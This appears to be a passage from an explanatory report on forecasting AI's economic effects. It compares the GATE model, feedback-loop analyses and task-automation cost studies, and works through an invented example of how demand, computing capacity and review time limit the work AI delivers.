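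| Method | Inputs | Mechanism | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Investment, efficiency of chips and software, labour, capital | More computing power automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power | Yearly growth, investment and share of tasks automated | No separate limits for electricity, data or regulation |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Evidence on data, money, energy, water and public opposition | Feedback loops | Diagrams of how growth could slow or collapse | No quantities or dates |
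| Svanberg and colleagues | Performance a task needs, cost of a suitable system, wages | Compares the system's cost with the wages it would save | Share of wages worth automating | Covers only computer vision, at costs from 2024 or earlier |

### From computing power to economic growth

GATE measures computing power as effective compute, which counts better software as well as more hardware. As it grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. Below a threshold, the share stays at its starting level, f₀. Above the threshold it is

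f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × n/G

where n is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute since the threshold, and G is the number it takes to get from the threshold to full automation. If AI starts with 10% of tasks and G is 5, each tenfold increase adds 18 percentage points. If G is 10, it adds 9. Nobody has measured G, so users of the model choose a value.

GATE uses the computing power left over from training to run the models. It divides this computing power by the amount each task requires to get a number of "digital workers". It then combines these with human workers in the same constant-elasticity formula that Jones and Tonetti use, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. An imaginary planner then decides how much of the output people consume and how much goes into chips, research and other capital.

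GATE represents a shortage of chips as a rising price. If x is the computing power added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, each unit costs on average

((1 + ax)^k − 1) / (akx)

times the ordinary price, where a and k set how steeply the price rises. Epoch AI considers values of k above 2. With a at 1 and k at 3, adding as much computing power in a year as already exists costs 2.3 times the ordinary price per unit, and adding three times as much costs 7 times the ordinary price.

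This is a sensible way to model a shortage that money can partly relieve, but a poor way to model a five-year wait for a gas turbine or a governor's order to stop connecting data centres. The *GATE* paper lists electricity, training data and regulation among the limits that later versions could include.

The model's limit on waste heat caps computing at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, about 300 million times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could do. Even if computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the world would not reach the cap until about 2047.

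Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that under their model's default settings, world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. The model predicts 23% growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. It also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, more than 25 times the annual rate that companies were approaching in 2026.

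A version of the model meant to be more realistic included developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI will ever automate, and workers who never move to new tasks. With all three, growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks. The first two lowered initial investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%.

Potlogea and Ho take the gap between predicted and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also allow that the model, GATE, may lack something investors can see, which is the more likely explanation. The missing factor could be the delay between a capability and its use, because GATE assumes that AI is put to work on a task as soon as that is possible and worthwhile. It could also be the need for robots, since the model assumes that software alone can replace people at every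 task. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, advises against reading the results as precise predictions. A later Epoch AI review lists calibration with real-world data as work still to do.

### Feedback and delay

System dynamics is the study of quantities that affect one another over time. In a reinforcing loop, growth causes more growth, as when better AI attracts investment that pays for even better AI. In a balancing loop, growth weakens its own causes. The best-known application is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report based on a model of population, industry and agriculture on a finite planet.

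Bhardwaj and colleagues describe six barriers to the growth of AI: diminishing returns from larger models, scarce training data, weak returns on investment, energy shortages, demands that companies account for environmental damage, and organised public resistance. Their most useful analysis covers what happens when companies try to remove a barrier. For example, they cite an estimate that a leading training run in 2030 will need a 24th as much power per unit of computation as the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 did in 2024, but will draw roughly 200 times as much power in total because it will use far more computation.

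Some remedies for a constraint may make it worse. Companies can relieve a shortage of training data for a while by using text written by other models. But as more of this text spreads online, good human writing becomes harder to find. Wordfreq, a project that tracked how people use words, shut down in 2024 because AI-generated text had polluted its data.

The diagrams have no numbers, so they fit a slowdown in 2027 as well as one in 2050. A forecaster can add numbers by writing an equation for each loop. The simplest equation for growth towards a limit is

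growth rate = g × (1 − x/K)

where x is the current level, K is the limit, and g is the growth rate far below the limit. Growth has halved by the time x reaches half of K.

If x doubles every nine months, as the computing power of newly sold AI chips has recently done, overestimating K by a factor of two doubles the forecast final level but delays the forecast slowdown by only about nine months. A rough estimate of a limit can therefore be good enough to predict when growth will slow, even if it is useless for predicting how far growth will go.

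Feedback loops can also change. In January 2025, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that social and environmental harm did not yet slow the growth of AI, because nobody held companies accountable for the harm. After the 2026 halts in Texas and New York, a diagram of these loops would need a link from local harm to the number of data centres that companies can build.

### When is a task worth automating?

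Many studies of AI and jobs measure only how exposed tasks are to AI. *Beyond AI Exposure* also considers cost. For tasks that involve computer vision (software that interprets images), it estimates how well a system would have to perform, what kind of system could perform that well, and whether a firm would gain by building it.

Only 23% of the wages that firms pay for vision work go to tasks they would save money by automating, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that the researchers attribute this to large upfront costs. Most vision systems would pay for themselves only if a supplier offered one system as a cloud service to a whole sector or the whole economy.

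An invented example shows why scale matters. Suppose a system costs $200,000 a year to build and maintain, and takes over a task that fills 5% of the time of an employee who earns $50,000. The saving is $2,500 per employee, so a firm needs more than 80 such employees to save money overall. A supplier that serves 100 firms with ten such employees each can save them a total of $2.5 million a year in labor with the same system.

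The method is more useful to a forecaster than the 23% figure, which is probably too low for office work today. Developers of large language models spread their costs over millions of customers, and one model can do many tasks without separate training for each. But every firm still has to connect the model to its own records and check the results, so some fixed cost remains.

Other researchers extended this approach in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which examines when a firm should automate only part of a task. The paper estimates the difficulty of more than 420 vision tasks from the number of separate judgments each task requires and the number of categories in each judgment. A system that helps a zoologist identify animals might make one judgment but choose among 500 species. The initial estimates came from ChatGPT, so they need checking against real projects.

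*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) measures exposure for each task in each country. It counts a task as exposed only if available technology can do a significant part of it well and reliably enough, at an acceptable cost. The country matters because local wages affect what cost is acceptable. If the employee in the invented example earned $5,000 instead of $50,000, the firm would need more than 800 such employees to justify the system.

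### Building a forecast step by step

The same reasoning works for a whole economy. The example below uses invented numbers for an imaginary country with 10 million office workers.

The forecaster starts by choosing a social outcome that somebody can measure. For example, the forecaster can use time records and surveys to check a prediction of how many hours a day AI saves office workers, but "AI transforms office work" is too vague to check.

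Next she lists the inputs. People want AI to do a certain amount of work, and the country's computing power can supply a certain amount:

demand = workers × adoption × share of tasks × hours per day

capacity = tokens per day / tokens per hour of human work

delivered work = the smaller of demand and capacity

Adoption is the share of workers who use AI in their jobs, and the share of tasks is the part of their working time that AI can take over. Tokens per hour of human work is the number of tokens a model processes to do what a person does in an hour.

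She then measures each input. Suppose 20% of workers have adopted AI, it can do 30% of their tasks, and they work 8 hours a day. Demand is 10 million workers × 0.2 × 0.3 × 8 hours, or 4.8 million hours a day. If the country can process 20 trillion tokens a day and AI needs 5 million to do an hour of human work, capacity is 4 million hours a day. Delivered work is therefore 4 million hours a day, and computing power is the binding constraint.

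To confirm this, she changes one input at a time. The table also shows how many of the saved hours remain if people spend a quarter of them reviewing AI's work. All figures are in millions of hours a day.

| Case | Demand | Capacity | Delivered work | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| AI can do twice the share of tasks | 9.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
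| Capacity doubles | 4.8 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Both double | 9.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Adoption halves | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

When computing power is short, doubling the share of tasks AI can do doesn't increase the amount of work it delivers, even though a capability curve would show great progress. Doubling computing capacity raises delivered work by only 20%, to 4.8 million hours, because demand then becomes the limit. After review, 3.6 million of those hours are left.

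Someone who looked only at capability might estimate that AI can do 30% of the tasks of 10 million people, or 24 million hours of work a day. That is eight times the 3 million hours that AI saves at the starting point. Those 3 million hours equal the working time of 375,000 people, or 3.75% of the workforce, but they aren't yet a forecast of employment, because employers could use the time to produce more instead of cutting jobs.

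### How constraints respond to price and time

A constraint that binds today may disappear before the target date, so the forecaster also needs the growth rate of each input. Suppose adoption and the share of tasks each double over two years, while computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. After two years, demand reaches 19.2 million hours a day and capacity reaches 25 million. Computing capacity stops being the binding constraint after about ten months.

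If the number of tokens AI needs to do an hour's worth of human work also doubles each year, for example because agents keep longer records of what they are doing, capacity rises only to 6.25 million hours in two years. Computing power remains the binding constraint throughout. This one input, which capability curves leave out, changes the forecast for delivered work by a factor of about three.

Prices also respond to a shortage. At the starting point, people want 4.8 million hours of AI work but can get only 4 million, so the price rises until they want a sixth less. If a 10% higher price reduces use by about 5%, the price has to rise by 44%. Some users then give up their least valuable tasks, and others switch to smaller models. If switching cuts average use from 5 million tokens per hour of work to 4 million, the existing chips can supply 5 million hours, which ends the shortage.

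A forecaster should ask how much of each constraint spending can remove within a month, a year and five years. Employers can switch models within a month, but new data centres and large turbines take years. The forecaster should take these times from order books and construction records, not from guesses like the floor costs in the solar projections.

Government decisions need different treatment because a ban can begin or end overnight. A forecaster can assign a probability to the ban and calculate the outcome with and without it. Averaging the two outcomes would give a mild, permanent shortage, which is unlikely to happen.

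### Running cases and choosing indicators

A forecaster should calculate the result for many combinations of inputs and then average the results, because using only the average of each input can give the wrong answer. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 2.4 million or 7.2 million hours, and capacity is 4 million. AI delivers 2.4 million hours in the low case and 4 million in the high case, where capacity is the limit, so the average is 3.2 million. Using the average demand of 4.8 million would give 4 million, which is too high because limited capacity keeps the high case from fully offsetting the low case.

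A few named cases are easier to discuss than thousands of combinations of inputs. The IEA uses such cases to project data centres' electricity use. Each case should be internally consistent, since the inputs affect one another. If AI becomes much more useful, more people will adopt it and companies will build more data centres. A case that halves adoption while doubling data-centre capacity is therefore unlikely, unless investors have made a serious mistake.

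Finally, the forecaster should publish the indicators that would change her result. In the example, these are the price of renting AI chips, the tokens used per hour of work, the share of working hours that involve AI, and the time people spend on review. If rental prices fall while adoption keeps rising, computing power is probably no longer the binding constraint, and she should watch demand more closely. If review time falls from a quarter of the time saved to a tenth, the hours left over after review rise by 20%, even with no change in the model's test scores.

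Sarma and colleagues also recommend concrete triggers for reassessing a forecast, such as AI completing without help software projects that last several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. However, they advise against tying automatic responses to such thresholds. It is hard to know years in advance which threshold will matter. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but none of them alone changed policy dramatically.

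### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast depends on a stated assumption. One example is "If capacity doubles and nothing else changes, AI will save 3.6 million hours a day." If there is a 60% chance that capacity doubles and a 40% chance that it stays the same, the overall forecast is 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.4 × 3.0, or about 3.4 million hours a day.

Separating the two parts makes a disagreement easier to resolve. Forecasters who expect 3.1 million and 3.5 million hours may disagree only about how many chips companies will buy, and forecasters who both expect 3.4 million may have completely different reasons. Separating the parts also makes it easier to see what went wrong if the forecast fails.

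Conditional forecasts are also more useful to governments. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. They propose asking how the forecast would differ under different investment levels, strategies or diplomatic agreements.

Conditional forecasts can mislead when used this way. Governments are more likely to pause data centre construction when AI is booming, because that is when the grid is under strain. AI use might therefore be higher in futures with a pause than in futures without one, even though the pause itself reduces it. A forecaster who wants to know the effect of a pause has to compare futures that are otherwise alike. The two formulas in the example let her do this by changing capacity while holding demand fixed.

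Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because nobody can tell whether a forecast was right if its condition never comes true. A forecaster could avoid being proved wrong by choosing unlikely conditions, so she should state how probable each condition is and publish an unconditional forecast as well.

### RAND's proposals for independent testing

Small teams build most influential AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues want other researchers to replicate models such as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report and test which assumptions affect the results most. They also want competing models with different structures, a public record of each model's assumptions, and red teams that look for situations where a forecast would fail. The institutions that do this work should be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

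Sarma and colleagues also propose forecasting tournaments with questions that can be settled within six months to two years. A tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015 showed that scoring forecasts can identify people and methods that do much better than average. Organisers could give those forecasters more weight on longer-term questions, although Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones.

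The proposal most relevant to constraints is to build models of diffusion that include regulation, organisations and infrastructure, with separate versions for different sectors. Hospitals and software companies would then have different adoption rates and amounts of review. Such models need data that AI companies already have, such as how many firms use a product, how often, and for what. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies publish more of it. They would also like more economists and organisational researchers to work on AI forecasting, because computer scientists currently dominate the field.

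Sarma and colleagues hold up climate modelling as an example of the scrutiny that AI forecasts should get. The example is only partly encouraging, because some climate researchers badly overestimated the future cost of solar power despite having plenty of colleagues to review their work. Many of them used integrated assessment models, which combine technology and economics in one simulation, as GATE does. Reviewers who share an assumption may not expose it. Sarma and colleagues also recommend comparing forecasts with outcomes, which is a better test. The *GATE* paper likewise calls for a public collection of AI models and for studies that compare their past performance.

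### Do extra parameters hide more error?

The main objection to all these methods is that they add inputs, each of which can be wrong, while a trend line needs only a starting level and a slope. If four independent inputs are each typically off by a factor of 1.5, their product is typically off by a factor of about 2.3. With nine such inputs, the factor is 3.4.

Extra inputs also give a modeller more ways to get the answer she expects, even if she doesn't intend to deceive anyone. She can look for a missing constraint when a result seems too high, and may stop looking when it seems reasonable. As Potlogea and Ho added bottlenecks to moderate GATE's results, they increasingly wondered whether they were forcing the model towards an outcome they had already chosen, so they left the additions switched off by default. This protects the model from one kind of bias, but its creators don't believe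 the default forecast.

Part of the objection is mistaken, because leaving an input out doesn't remove the uncertainty about it. Somebody who goes straight from "AI can do 30% of tasks" to 24 million hours has assumed that everyone uses AI, that there is enough computing power, and that nobody needs to check the results. The formula for delivered work makes those assumptions explicit, so other people can challenge them. A trend line in delivered work is harder to criticise on these grounds, since past adoption and shortages have already affected the data, but it goes wrong when adoption or shortages depart from their past pattern.

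A model with more parts also makes more predictions that people can check early. GATE's growth forecasts for the 2030s can't be checked for years, but its investment figure for 2025 was already far from actual investment when Potlogea and Ho published it. A growth curve alone would not have included an investment figure to check.

Sensitivity tests show which inputs deserve the most attention. In the invented example, raising capacity by 10% raises delivered work by 10%, while raising the share of tasks AI can do has no effect. A forecaster with a limited budget should therefore spend it on measuring tokens rather than testing the model's abilities. But small changes can mislead, because a different constraint may take over when the change is larger. Raising capacity by 50% raises delivered work by only 20%, because demand becomes the limit. The forecaster also has to try large changes, and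 change several inputs together, to find where the binding constraint switches.

These tests can't reveal the effect of a constraint that the model leaves out. The *GATE* paper concedes that trying a range of values would not fully address flaws in the model's structure. No setting of GATE's existing parameters would show the effect of a hospital's legal liability, for example.

A forecaster can also check the constraint model by comparing it with a plain trend line. Suppose delivered work in the invented country has doubled every year and now stands at 4 million hours. The trend line predicts 8 million next year. With the growth rates given earlier, the constraint model predicts 9.6 million if the number of tokens per hour stays the same, and 5 million if it doubles. The forecaster should publish all three figures in advance. If the true figure is 8 million, the model's extra inputs have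 made the forecast worse.

One year's result could be luck, so a forecaster should repeat the comparison on past data, using only what people knew at the time. She should normally drop any input that doesn't reduce the error in those tests. The exception is an input that has hardly varied, because past data can't show the effect of changing it. Electricity supply, for example, might have had no visible effect on AI in 2022 and still limit it in 2028. To include such a constraint, she needs direct evidence from outside the model, such as a queue of confirmed orders, and should show the forecast with and without the constraint.
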